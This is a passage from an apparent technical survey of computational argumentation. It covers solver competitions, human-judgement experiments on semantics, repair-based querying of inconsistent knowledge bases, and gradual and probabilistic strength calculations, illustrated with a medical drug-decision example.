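Most solvers translate the graph into a formula of true-or-false variables and pass it to a SAT solver, a general program for such formulas. For the graph with A, B, C and D, each argument gets a variable that is true if the argument is in the set. The formula rules out A and B both being true, and likewise B and C, and C and D. It also requires D to be true if B is true, because only D can answer C, and C to be false, because nothing can answer D. To check whether B is credulously accepted, the solver adds "B is true" and looks for values that satisfy the formula. It finds the set {B, D}, so B is accepted.

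The International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA) tests these programs every two years. Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner describe the latest edition, held in 2025, in *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*. It used 322 graphs of at least 100 arguments each and allowed 20 minutes per question. A solver's score is its average time in seconds, with each failure counted as 2,400 seconds. In ICCMA's *Results and Data*, a solver called mu-toksia has the best score on both main questions about preferred extensions, with 88 for whether an argument is in some preferred extension and 127 for whether it is in all of them. With those averages, it can have failed at most 11 times on the first question and 17 on the second, so it answered at least about 95% of each.

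The size of a graph is a poor guide to its difficulty. The 2023 graphs had up to 2.5 million arguments, but Järvisalo and colleagues found that some of the graphs on which every solver failed had only a few hundred. Those failures were on questions about two other semantics, semi-stable and stage, for which deciding acceptance is about as hard as the last question in the table.

The grounded extension was a good shortcut in the same competition. To decide whether an argument is in every preferred extension, the program harper++ only checks whether it is in the grounded extension. Its "yes" answers are always right, because every preferred extension includes the grounded one, but its "no" answers can be wrong. It was right on 300 graphs. Always answering "no" would have been right on 271 of the 303 graphs that exact solvers could settle, but harper++ must also have found at least 29 of the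 32 cases where the answer was "yes". In 2025 it got 304 of 322 right, two fewer than the best program in the track for inexact solvers.

Building the graph can take more computation than evaluating it. The 2023 competition also included 400 problems in assumption-based argumentation. ASPforABA, which works on sets of assumptions without constructing the arguments, answered 376 of the 400 questions about whether a conclusion follows from every preferred extension. AcbAr, which first translates the problem into a graph, answered 217. A program that has to explain its answer would still need to build the relevant arguments, but could do so after finding the answer.

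Many of the competition's graphs come from random generators, and others from sources such as traffic networks and planning problems, so the results are weak evidence about medical or legal files. One of the 2025 generators for assumption-based problems drew on a real-world application, and Apostolakis and colleagues describe its problems as computationally simple for the questions asked. A single patient's file may contain only a few dozen arguments, and getting them right will probably be a bigger obstacle than computing time.

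### Whether people judge in the same way

Researchers have usually defended a semantics by appealing to its formal properties or to their strong intuitions about invented examples. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, instead tested people's judgements about reinstatement, in which an argument becomes acceptable again because another argument defeats its attacker. In the patient's case, C reinstates A by defeating A's attacker.

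One experiment used three arguments in a chain. The other used four, two of which attacked both each other and the objection, like the two notes about the blood sample. According to the summary in a later study, *Reasoning on conflicting information*, people's confidence in an argument fell when another argument attacked it and rose again when something attacked the attacker. The same happened when the two arguments defending it attacked each other.

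All the standard semantics predict the recovery in the three-argument chain, so that experiment could not distinguish between them. The four-argument case could, because the grounded semantics leaves the first argument undecided and the preferred semantics accepts it. Rahwan and colleagues concluded that the preferred semantics predicted people's judgements better. But a rise in confidence is weak evidence that people reason about whole extensions, because the participants may just have trusted an objection less once somebody had challenged it.

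Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, studied an earlier step, whether people see the same graph. They showed participants dialogues in five stages. At each stage, participants said how much they agreed with each statement and why, and how they thought the statements were related. Participants often saw different relations from those the researchers had intended, and some were sure that two statements were connected but not sure how. Participants also used knowledge of their own that they did not always disclose, and new, correct information did not necessarily change their minds.

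Polberg and Hunter call their results only indicative because the study was exploratory. If the results hold, many disagreements between a user and a program will be about the arrows in the graph, and changing the semantics will not resolve them. The participants also expressed more degrees of agreement than the three labels accepted, rejected and undecided can represent, which is one reason to give arguments numerical strengths.

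*Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019) compared six semantics on more complicated graphs. The participants, 61 undergraduates, were asked to imagine looking for treasure on an island where some inhabitants lie. Each argument consisted of an islander's statement about where to dig, and many included a claim that another islander was not trustworthy, which created an attack. The 12 graphs had three to eight arguments each, 60 in all, and each student worked on six graphs. Students saw the text and a drawing of the graph, marked each argument "accept", "undecided" or "reject", discussed the graph in a small group and then gave a final individual answer.

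The best predictors were the grounded semantics and CF2, a semantics that does not require accepted arguments to defend themselves. CF2 splits the graph into clusters of arguments that are linked in circles. In each cluster, it accepts a largest possible conflict-free set, after removing the arguments attacked by its choices in earlier clusters. For example, three islanders stand in a ring, and each calls the next one a liar. None can answer their accuser, so Dung's semantics accept none of the three statements. CF2 gives three extensions, each accepting one islander's statement. If all three also call a fourth islander a liar, CF2 rejects the fourth islander's statement, while the grounded and preferred semantics leave it undecided.

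The table shows the percentage of final answers that each semantics predicted correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. Cramer and Guillaume counted students as coherent if more than 80% of their answers fitted rules that all six semantics share, such as rejecting an argument when they accept its attacker.

| Semantics | All 61 students | 49 coherent students | 27 coherent students who departed from the grounded semantics |
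|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 75.0 | 82.8 | 73.1 |
| CF2 | 75.5 | 82.2 | 79.8 |
| Preferred | 68.4 | 75.2 | 73.7 |

The grounded semantics did well partly because of how the test was built. Under this semantics, 48 of the 60 arguments were undecided, so someone who answered "undecided" every time would have matched it 80% of the time, more often than the students did. The instructions had also taught the students to mark two arguments as undecided when they attack each other. Cramer and Guillaume found that 22 of the coherent students followed a simple strategy of choosing "undecided" whenever there was some reason for doubt. CF2 best fitted the other 27, but this group was selected for departing from the grounded semantics, which was therefore bound to fit them worse.

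In an earlier study by the same researchers, which used only three graphs, CF2 predicted people's answers better than the grounded semantics did. They suspect that the harder task in 2019 led more students to answer "undecided". If so, the semantics that best describes people's judgements depends partly on how much effort the problem demands, and a busy doctor may judge differently from one with time to think.

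CF2 predicted the students' judgements poorly on one graph, which had a ring of six arguments. Only 33% of the 27 students' judgements on that graph agreed with CF2, while 60% agreed with the preferred semantics and several others. *SCF2* (Cramer and van der Torre, 2019) proposed a modified semantics that handles such rings as most of the students did. This semantics also predicted the existing answers slightly better than CF2 and the grounded semantics, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it still needs to be tested on new data.

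These experiments give a designer little reason to replace the grounded semantics in an advisory system. The participants in the largest comparison were students judging an invented story, and a semantics that matches their judgments is not necessarily right. CF2 also has a drawback for systems that build their arguments from rules. Cramer and Guillaume point out that in ASPIC+ it violates closure under strict rules, so a program could accept that John is married without accepting that he has a wife. The results are more useful for predicting where users will be surprised. Someone who rejects a claim because every member of a group of arguments that attack one another also attacks the claim will want to know why the program calls it undecided.

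## Arguing over a contradictory knowledge base or repairing it

A program can handle a contradictory knowledge base without building arguments, by taking its largest consistent parts and checking what follows from each. Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor developed this approach in 1970, 25 years before Dung's paper, and in some settings it gives the same answers as argumentation. Vesic (2014), in *Identifying the Class of Maxi-Consistent Operators in Argumentation*, reports that some researchers see this match as a main objection to argumentation based purely on logic, because building a graph of arguments then seems to add nothing.

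### Repairs and how to query them

A repair is a consistent part of the knowledge base that would become inconsistent if anything left out were added back. Repairs can therefore differ in size. In research on ontologies, which are sets of general rules about a subject, a repair usually drops only facts. Bienvenu's *A Short Survey on Inconsistency Handling in Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* concentrates on this case, where the ontology is reliable and any errors are in the data.

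Suppose a patient's file has three entries: the patient takes ibuprofen, takes naproxen and has joint pain. A constraint forbids taking both drugs, and the ontology has a rule for each drug that anyone who takes it is on an anti-inflammatory. The file has two repairs, {ibuprofen, joint pain} and {naproxen, joint pain}. *Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases* lists three common ways of querying them:

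- **Brave:** the answer holds in at least one repair.
- **AR:** the answer holds in every repair.
- **IAR:** the answer follows from the intersection, meaning the facts that all the repairs share.

Another method, ICR, first closes each repair by adding everything that the rules derive from it, and then takes the intersection. The four methods give different answers about the patient:

| Question | Brave | AR | ICR | IAR |
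|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the patient have joint pain? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Is the patient on an anti-inflammatory? | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Is there a drug that the patient takes? | yes | yes | no | no |
| Does the patient take ibuprofen? | yes | no | no | no |

The two repairs share only the joint pain, which does not imply that the patient is on an anti-inflammatory. But each repair separately implies that the patient is on one, and a doctor about to prescribe another needs to know that fact more than the drug's name. Under ICR, the answer to the third question is "no" because the closed repairs contain different drugs and so share no entry about taking a particular one.

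*ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (Haak, Koopmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which one glucose reading is high and another is low. Either reading would mean a glycemic crisis, so the crisis holds in every repair even though neither reading is in every repair.

Checking whether an answer holds in every repair is coNP-complete even in DL-Lite, a family of simple ontology languages. Bienvenu, Bourgaux and Goasdoué nevertheless found an efficient method in *Computing and Explaining Query Answers over Inconsistent DL-Lite Knowledge Bases*. It accepts answers that follow from the intersection of the repairs, since these hold in every repair, and rejects answers that fail the brave test, since these hold in none. Both tests are easy to compute, so the program needs a SAT solver only for the remaining answers.

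### When the two methods agree

Cayrol (1995), in *On the Relation Between Argumentation and Non-Monotonic Coherence-Based Entailment*, proved that repairs correspond one-to-one with stable extensions if the program builds every deductive argument and uses an attack called direct undercut. In a direct undercut, the claim of one argument denies a single premise of another. The extension for a repair S contains all the arguments whose premises are in S. It is stable for the following reasons:

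1. Arguments built from S cannot attack each other, because an attack requires contradictory premises and S is consistent.
2. Every other argument has some premise p outside S. Adding p to S would make it inconsistent, so S implies not-p.
3. Some argument built from S therefore claims not-p and attacks the outside argument.

Proving the full theorem also requires showing that there are no other stable extensions. Vesic extended the result to preferred extensions and compared ten definitions of attack. Only three of them, including direct undercut, make the stable and preferred extensions match the repairs. The grounded semantics cannot match the repairs one-to-one under any definition, because it always gives a single extension, while there may be several repairs.

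For ontologies, the following rules give the same answers:

| Repair rule | Matching rule in argumentation |
|---|---|
| IAR | The answer follows from the conclusions of the grounded extension. |
| ICR | The answer follows from the conclusions shared by all stable or all preferred extensions (sceptical acceptance). |
| AR | The answer follows from the conclusions of each stable or preferred extension, taken separately (universal acceptance). |
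| Brave | The answer follows from the conclusions of at least one stable or preferred extension. |

Sceptical acceptance here requires a conclusion, rather than any single argument for it, to be in both extensions. The conclusion that the patient is "on an anti-inflammatory" is accepted because one extension contains an argument for it that uses the ibuprofen entry, and the other contains an argument that uses the naproxen entry. A program that required the same argument to be in both extensions would not accept this conclusion.

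### Conflicts among three or more facts

The constraint in the example may be wrong, since some patients take both drugs against advice. Suppose the program can drop the constraint just as it can drop the other statements. If we leave out the joint pain, the knowledge base is {a, b, not both a and b}, where a is "takes ibuprofen" and b is "takes naproxen". Any two of these statements are compatible, but all three together are contradictory, so there are three repairs, each containing two of the statements.

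If each statement is an argument and arrows join only statements that contradict each other, the graph has no arrows, so every semantics from the previous section accepts all three statements.

Arguments that combine several premises can solve this, but only with a suitable definition of attack. Under direct undercut, the premises b and "not both" give an argument for not-a, which attacks the argument for a. Defending the arguments for the three single statements against all such attacks requires an argument that attacks one of the three, so no admissible set contains them all.

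Combining canonical undercuts with Dung's semantics fails here. A canonical undercut denies that its target's premises are all true. Since b implies that a and "not both" cannot both be true, an argument from b alone attacks every argument built from that pair. In the same way, an argument from a alone, or from "not both" alone, attacks every argument built from the other two statements. The arguments from single statements therefore form a stable extension whose premises contradict one another.

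Another solution is to let a set of arguments attack jointly. Then a and b together attack "not both", and each of the other pairs attacks the remaining statement, so the program can accept any two statements but not all three. Mahmood, Virtema and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to databases in *Inconsistent Databases and Argumentation Frameworks with Collective Attacks*, building on earlier work on ontologies. Each fact is an argument. A minimal conflict is a set of facts that violates a constraint although no smaller part of it does. For each fact in a minimal conflict, all the others jointly attack it.

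In their example, orders 1 and 3 are in the same shipment, but order 1 goes to a customer in Paderborn and order 3 to one in Sheffield, which a constraint forbids. The conflicting facts are the two orders and the two customers' locations. Orders 1 and 5 also conflict, because they are from the same customer for the same product. The database has four repairs. One drops only order 1, and each of the others drops order 5 along with either order 3 or one of the locations.

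When every constraint forbids some combination of facts, as in this example, the repairs are the same sets as the stable extensions, the preferred extensions and the naive extensions, which are the maximal conflict-free sets. The objection is strongest here, since the program can ignore defence and "extension" is little more than a new name for a repair. Heyninck and Arieli, in *On the Semantics of Simple Contrapositive Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, found that preferred and stable extensions also coincide with naive ones in some forms of assumption-based argumentation.

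Defence matters more when a constraint requires a fact to be present, such as an employee record for every department. Mahmood and colleagues add an extra argument that attacks both the department's record and itself. An employee's record attacks this extra argument and so defends the department's record. A department without employees has no defence, so the program rejects its record. In general, only the preferred extensions match the repairs here. If both kinds of constraint are present, deciding whether a fact is in every repair can be Π₂ᵖ-complete, as hard as deciding whether an argument is in every preferred extension.

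Many databases do not need joint attacks. For example, if each person can have only one date of death, any violation of this constraint involves just two records, so ordinary arrows are enough.

### Where the answers differ

The match with repairs depends on building every argument the knowledge base allows, which people in a discussion rarely do. Suppose a doctor argues that the patient takes ibuprofen and is therefore on an anti-inflammatory, and a colleague replies that the patient does not take ibuprofen. If the graph contains only these two arguments, the colleague wins. But the statements they used have two repairs, one with ibuprofen and one without, and nothing favours either. The colleague wins only because nobody entered the bare claim "the patient takes ibuprofen" as a counterargument. Vesic gives an example of the same form and sees a case both for adding the missing arguments,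 which uses all the information, and for leaving them out, which keeps to what people actually argued.

Defeasible rules, which allow exceptions, are a more important difference. In the case of the painful joint, nobody disputes the pain, the kidney result or the nurse's note. The conflict comes from the rules, so a method that can drop only facts would have to discard a true fact to resolve it.

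Letting the program drop rules as well would not fully solve this, because a repair treats all members of a conflict equally unless the designer ranks them. An undercut works in only one direction, in that the note about the mislabelled sample is a reason not to infer weak kidneys from the result, but the result is no reason to doubt the note. A designer could express this direction through priorities, but it is built into ASPIC+.

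Vesic reports that, even in classical logic, a large class of argumentation systems gives consistent results that do not correspond to repairs. The objection therefore applies to particular systems, not to argumentation as a whole. However, a designer still has to show that these results are better than those obtained from repairs.

### Explaining the answers

Vesic replies that even when both approaches give the same answers, argumentation can still explain them. A program can show the argument for a conclusion, then the counterarguments, then the replies. So a hospital system could query repairs where that is faster, and construct arguments only when a doctor asks for an explanation.

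This reply is weaker than it looks, because repairs can also support explanations. Haak and colleagues describe earlier methods that explain a missing answer by pointing to facts that block it, and add a method that finds facts that would produce the answer if added. Hecham, Arioua and colleagues, in *An empirical evaluation of argumentation in explaining inconsistency tolerant query answering*, note that presenting a single supporting argument is equivalent to explaining by provenance, the record of which facts an answer came from. Any advantage of argumentation must then come from the objections and replies.

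Displaying the output of an argumentation system may not be enough either. In *Query Failure Explanation in Inconsistent Knowledge Bases*, Arioua, Tamani and colleagues describe a decision-support tool for packaging that already used argumentation, but the experts who tested it did not always understand its output. The researchers proposed explaining answers through a dialogue. In *Formalizing and Studying Dialectical Explanations in Inconsistent Knowledge Bases*, Arioua (2016) developed three kinds of explanation: a set of arguments for or against an answer, and two forms of dialogue between the user and the program. A prototype called DALEK used a knowledge base about durum wheat.

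In the dialogues that Hecham and colleagues describe, the user asks why the program gave an answer, and the program offers an argument. The user can then ask for a clarification, which shows the steps from premises to conclusion, or a deepening, which shows the constraint behind the conflict. For example, Victor is short-sighted and has a badge for a quarantine ward where everyone wears protective glasses. A user asks why the program does not conclude that Victor wears protective glasses. The program replies that Victor may be short-sighted, clarifies that short-sighted people wear eyeglasses, and then explains that nobody can wear both kinds at once. If the user still does not understand, the program can try another argument.

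Hecham and colleagues compared such dialogues with one-shot explanations. In the first experiment, 84 first-year computer science students worked on seven invented situations. In one, Jude is both a snake and a puma, which is impossible. All snakes wear sunglasses and all pumas wear running shoes. The students learned that the answer to "Does Jude wear sunglasses?" was no. One group saw only "No, because Jude is a puma", while the other read a conversation in which Bob explained the answer to Alice. The students then said whether Jude wears running shoes. The researchers judged the explanations by how often students answered this new question correctly and, if that did not differ significantly, by how quickly they did so.

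Some students objected that Bob had no right to say that Jude was a puma, since Jude was equally a snake. The researchers then ran a second experiment with 38 new students, in which Bob said Jude was "possibly" a puma. They concluded that dialogues were significantly more effective than one-shot explanations, but only when the wording made the explainer's intent clear.

The new wording also included the reasoning rule that, since both possibilities are open, it is safer to assume that Jude is not wearing sunglasses. The one-shot explanation in the example did not include this rule, although a student needed it to answer the next question. The improvement may therefore have come from this extra information, and a short paragraph with the same content might have worked as well. The students also read a finished conversation rather than questioning the program themselves.

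In another comparison, Arioua had users justify their own answers to test queries. The justifications averaged 89.31 in length after dialogues and 64.92 after one-shot explanations, with 119 in each group. Longer justifications may show more engagement, but they are not necessarily more accurate.

### Belief revision, paraconsistent logic and measures of inconsistency

Belief revision is the study of how a rational agent should change a theory when new information contradicts it. In the standard account, known as AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, the agent always accepts the new information. If the naproxen entry arrived last and the constraint were fixed, the program would accept naproxen and give up ibuprofen. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, recommend that fact-checkers who correct published verdicts use a variant that can reject new information of low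 credibility. None of the 121 works they reviewed applied it to that task. Belief revision suits a program that needs one current view, but a program that stores only the revised theory may be unable to restore what it gave up if the new entry turns out to be wrong.

Researchers have also combined argumentation with paraconsistent logic, which would keep both entries without making every statement follow from the contradiction. *An argumentation system for reasoning with conflict-minimal paraconsistent ALC* (2014) uses a paraconsistent version of ALC, an ontology language, and considers only interpretations with as little conflict as possible. A conclusion holds in all of these interpretations exactly when every stable extension contains an argument for it, though the argument may differ between extensions.

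Measures of inconsistency describe how contradictory a knowledge base is, but not what to conclude from it. One simple measure counts the minimal conflicts, and another counts the facts involved in them. The database of orders scores two on the first and five on the second. Such counts can help a person decide where to start correcting the data. Order 1 is the only fact in both conflicts, so it is a sensible record to check first.

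## Weighing arguments when the information is uncertain

A graph of attacks shows that the kidney argument counts against the drug, but not by how much. It also can't show that P, the failed paracetamol, favours the drug, because P doesn't attack anything. Gradual semantics deal with both problems by giving each argument a starting score, which its supporters raise and its attackers lower. The result is a strength between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict of accepted, rejected or undecided.

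### Two ways to calculate strength

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) consists of a set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation, and a function τ that gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1. A gradual semantics takes a QBAF as input and computes a final strength, σ, for each argument. Most semantics first combine the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters into one number, then use that number to raise or lower the argument's base score. If the graph has no cycles, a program can compute all the strengths in one pass, starting with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters.

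DF-QuAD, which Rago, Toni and colleagues introduced in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, combines attackers and supporters separately. For an argument a:

- v⁻ = 1 − (1 − σ(b₁)) × (1 − σ(b₂)) × …, where b₁, b₂ and so on are the attackers of a
- v⁺ is the same expression for the supporters of a
- If v⁻ ≥ v⁺, then σ(a) = τ(a) − τ(a) × (v⁻ − v⁺)
- If v⁺ > v⁻, then σ(a) = τ(a) + (1 − τ(a)) × (v⁺ − v⁻)

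An argument without attackers has v⁻ = 0. Attackers with strengths 0.5 and 0.4 combine to 0.7, because the second adds 0.4 of the remaining distance from 0.5 to 1.

Quadratic energy simply adds strengths up. Potyka (2018), in *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems*, compares it to physical forces, with attackers pushing an argument towards 0, supporters pushing it towards 1, and the base score pulling it back. The formulas are:

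- E = the sum of the supporters' strengths minus the sum of the attackers' strengths
- h(x) = x² / (1 + x²) if x is positive, and 0 otherwise
- σ(a) = τ(a) − τ(a) × h(−E) + (1 − τ(a)) × h(E)

Because of the square, a small imbalance has very little effect. An E of −0.2 takes less than 4% off the base score, while −1 takes off half and −2 takes off 80%.

### The painful joint in numbers

This example uses the version of the case in which the kidney rule has priority, so B attacks A but A does not attack B. C attacks B, D attacks C, and P can now support A. The base scores below are invented.

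| Argument | Base score | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: the note is in the wrong file | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C: the sample was mislabelled | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.387 |
| B: weak kidneys, so no drug | 0.8 | 0.744 | 0.696 |
| P: paracetamol failed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A: give the drug | 0.6 | 0.454 | 0.578 |

Under DF-QuAD, D reduces C to 0.7 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.07, and C reduces B to 0.8 × (1 − 0.07) = 0.744. B outweighs P by 0.244, so A ends at 0.6 × (1 − 0.244) = 0.454. Under quadratic energy, h(0.9) is 0.448, so D reduces C only to 0.387, and C reduces B to 0.696. B then outweighs P by 0.196, but h(0.196) is only 0.037, so A ends at 0.578.

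If the program recommends the drug whenever A reaches 0.5, it advises against the drug under DF-QuAD and recommends it under quadratic energy, even though the file, graph and base scores are the same. The choice of semantics therefore affects the decision, so a system that reports "0.578, give the drug" should also state which formula and threshold it used.

The two formulas also react differently as information arrives:

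| Arguments in the graph | A under DF-QuAD | A under quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| A, P and B | 0.420 | 0.550 |
| C added | 0.704 | 0.599 |
| D added | 0.454 | 0.578 |

Under DF-QuAD, the recommendation changes twice, as it does under the grounded extension for this graph. Under quadratic energy, it never changes. B would need a strength of about 0.95 to bring A below 0.5, but B starts at 0.8 and has no supporters. With these base scores, no finding about the blood sample can affect the recommendation. A designer would probably not notice this from the formula alone.

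The disagreement depends on A starting above the threshold. If A starts at a neutral 0.5, the results are 0.378 and 0.482, and the decision is against the drug under both semantics. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, use a threshold of 0.5 and try both neutral and non-neutral base scores for the claim they are judging. Another option is to give every possible action a base score of 0.5 and choose the one with the highest final score.

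Civit, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation*, compare quadratic energy and DF-QuAD on a robot that feeds a patient and has to choose a slow or fast pace. For example, eating slowly is less stressful but may be boring, while eating quickly carries a small risk of swallowing problems. They generated 30,000 random combinations of user preferences and settings. The two methods chose the same pace in 85% of cases when the base scores were centred on 0.5, and in 81% when they were not. Random choices would agree about half the time. The graph had only six arguments besides the two options, so these rates may not carry over to other graphs, but they suggest that the methods also disagree outside contrived examples.

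### Choosing a semantics by principle

Researchers compare semantics by checking which general principles they satisfy. The main ones are:

- **Stability:** an argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base score.
- **Directionality:** an argument can affect another only along the arrows.
- **Balance:** equally strong attackers and supporters cancel out.
- **Monotonicity:** adding an attacker never makes an argument stronger, and adding a supporter never makes it weaker. The strict form requires a change whenever the added argument has any strength.
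- **Duality:** attacks and supports have mirror-image effects.
- **Open-mindedness:** enough strong arguments can move any base score arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

DF-QuAD fails strict monotonicity because it saturates. Rago, Čyras and Toni prove in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation* that one attacker with strength 1 brings the combined attack to 1, so further attackers add nothing. If the argument has no supporters, its final strength is 0 whatever its base score. If it has one supporter with strength 1, it keeps its base score, even against ten such attackers. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) list DF-QuAD as failing monotonicity altogether in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*. However, Potyka and Booth show in *Balancing Open-Mindedness and Conservativeness in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*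 that its way of combining arguments fails only the strict form.

Saturation can be useful when a designer wants a fact, such as a known allergy, to act as a veto. Civit and colleagues see this strong reaction as an advantage in safety-critical settings. But someone may enter 1 to mean "fairly sure" and create a veto by accident.

The Euler-based semantics has the opposite fault. It adds strengths as quadratic energy does, but its influence formula keeps an argument's strength from falling below the square of its base score. Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*, gives the example of an argument whose base score is 0.9, as are those of its attackers. With a hundred attackers it still has a strength of 0.81, while under quadratic energy ten attackers reduce it to about 0.01.

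A drawback of open-mindedness is that many weak arguments can also overwhelm a base score. Forty attackers with a strength of 0.05 each reduce it by 80% under quadratic energy and by 87% under DF-QuAD. In Potyka and Booth's example, many remarks in film reviews that the acting was okay should not add up to a verdict that it was great. They propose semantics that limit how far an argument can move according to the strength of its attackers and supporters.

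Alfano and colleagues also object that quadratic energy accounts for the difference E between supporting and attacking strength, but not for the total. Suppose a claim with a base score of 1 has two attackers at full strength. It falls to 0.2. If ten more attackers and ten supporters join, also at full strength, the claim stays at 0.2, although the debate is now almost even. Their modified quadratic energy replaces E with E × |E| divided by the total strength on both sides, which raises the claim's final score to 0.97. Another version divides by the strength of the stronger side instead. A second new semantics, DReLU, uses the same correction but changes the base score linearly and limits the result to between 0 and 1.

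Whether this is an improvement depends on what the arguments represent. If they are independent, equally informative tests, then under probability theory twelve results for a claim and ten against it are exactly as strong evidence as two for and none against, so quadratic energy treats them correctly. If they are opinions in a debate, a near tie may well be a reason to stay close to the starting point. The principles don't help to choose between the semantics, since according to Alfano and colleagues, quadratic energy and both new semantics satisfy all twelve that they consider.

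In the joint pain case, the new semantics give argument A strengths of 0.599 and 0.587, and the Euler-based one gives 0.564. Of the five semantics, only DF-QuAD's result counts against the drug. This doesn't show that DF-QuAD is wrong, because its result is also the only one that matches the grounded extension.

*On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) extends gradual semantics to arguments with internal structure.

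### When the numbers never settle

In a graph with cycles, the program has to update all the strengths repeatedly until they stop changing, and sometimes they never do. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) therefore allows "undefined" as a final strength.

In an example from Potyka's technical report, two arguments start with strengths of 0.9 and 0.1, and each attacks itself and supports the other. Under DF-QuAD, the first argument's strength goes from 0.9 to 0.18, then to 0.964, then to 0.065, and eventually alternates between values close to 1 and 0. The strengths also oscillate under the quadratic energy model. A program that stopped after a fixed number of rounds would report whichever value it had reached.

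One remedy is to weaken the influence of attackers and supporters until the updates are guaranteed to converge, but this also makes the semantics less open-minded. The other is to take smaller steps. If each round moves the strengths only halfway towards their new values, the two arguments settle at about 0.64 and 0.36. Continuous semantics shrink the steps towards zero and describe the changes with differential equations. Potyka and Booth know of no graph on which the continuous versions fail to converge, but nobody has proved that they always do.

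The 2026 semantics can also oscillate. Alfano and colleagues tested them on 3,000 random graphs with 100 to 3,000 arguments, and each semantics converged on at least 95% of the graphs. They also proved that a smoothed version of DReLU converges if the designer gives attackers and supporters little enough weight.

Some cycles cause no trouble. If A and B attack each other in the joint pain case, as they did before the kidney rule had priority, A's strength settles at 0.715 under DF-QuAD and 0.604 under quadratic energy. Both formulas then lead to recommending the drug, so a single attack can affect the recommendation as much as the choice of formula.

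### Probabilities over graphs and over beliefs

Probabilistic argumentation attaches probabilities to arguments in one of two ways. One is the constellations approach, which treats it as uncertain which arguments belong in the graph. To find the probability that an argument is accepted, a program applies an ordinary semantics to every possible graph and adds up the probabilities of the graphs in which the argument is accepted.

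For example, suppose A certainly belongs in the graph, while B belongs with probability 0.8, C with 0.7 and D with 0.9, all independently. There are eight possible graphs. Under the grounded semantics, A is acceptable in two situations:

1. B is absent, which has a probability of 0.2.
2. B and C are present and D is absent, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.056.

The probability that A is acceptable is therefore 0.256. Independence is a strong assumption, since a ward that mislabels samples may also misfile notes. If C and D can depend on each other in any way, the probability could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.28.

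Each uncertain argument doubles the number of possible graphs, so thirty uncertain arguments produce more than a billion. Alfano and colleagues contrast this with QBAFs, whose strengths are usually quick to compute. Attacks can also be uncertain. Polberg and Hunter found that people often see different relations between the same statements, and they think the approach suits this finding because each possible graph can represent one person's view.

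In the epistemic approach, the graph is fixed and an argument's probability expresses how strongly someone believes it is acceptable. *Probabilistic Argumentation with Epistemic Extensions and Incomplete Information* (2014) counts an argument as believed if its probability is above 0.5. Hunter and Thimm, in *Probabilistic Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, explain that, for a deductive argument, this belief can combine belief in the premises, the claim and the step between them.

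The graph restricts which beliefs are reasonable. If B attacks A, no extension contains both, so the probabilities that they are accepted cannot add up to more than 1. A doctor who gives B a probability of 0.8 can therefore give A at most 0.2. *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation* (2017) includes this constraint. It also combines the two approaches, for people who are unsure both which graph is right and what to accept within it.

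### Why a strength is not a probability

The final strengths in the joint pain case break this constraint. B attacks A, yet their strengths add up to 1.198 under DF-QuAD and 1.274 under quadratic energy, so they cannot be the probabilities that the arguments are accepted. A strength of 0.578 also does not mean that the drug would help 58% of such patients. A strength is the result of applying a chosen formula to chosen scores, and it is a probability only if the system is designed to produce probabilities. Potyka's *Abstract Argumentation with Markov Networks* does this by encoding argumentation problems in a type of graph that defines a probability distribution.

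Bayesian networks are the standard way to reason with probabilities in a graph. Each node is a variable, such as whether the kidneys are weak, and a table gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the variables that directly influence it. Suppose that 10% of similar patients have weak kidneys, and that the blood test comes back bad for 90% of those patients and for 10% of the others. After a bad result, the probability of weak kidneys is 50%. If there is a 30% chance that the blood came from a random other patient, the probability falls to 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%.

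Probabilistic reasoning also works from effects back to causes. If a second, correctly labelled test comes back normal, the chance that the first sample was mislabelled rises from 30% to 41%, because a mix-up would explain why the results differ. In a QBAF, directionality prevents this. C attacks B, so changes to B cannot affect C, and the designer would have to add an arrow from the second test to C to get the same effect.

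Weight of evidence is a simpler Bayesian method that scores each finding separately. The score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the finding is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. A bad kidney result is nine times as likely if the kidneys are weak, so it multiplies the odds of weak kidneys by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. If the findings are independent given the hypothesis, the program can add their scores.

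Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, argue that weighted QBAFs are better than weight of evidence for showing doctors several hypotheses with the evidence for and against each. In a QBAF, one hypothesis can support or attack another, evidence can attack other evidence, and users can challenge any part of the graph. This position paper does not test the two methods against each other. Its argument about structure is weaker when QBAFs are compared with Bayesian networks, which can also represent links between hypotheses.

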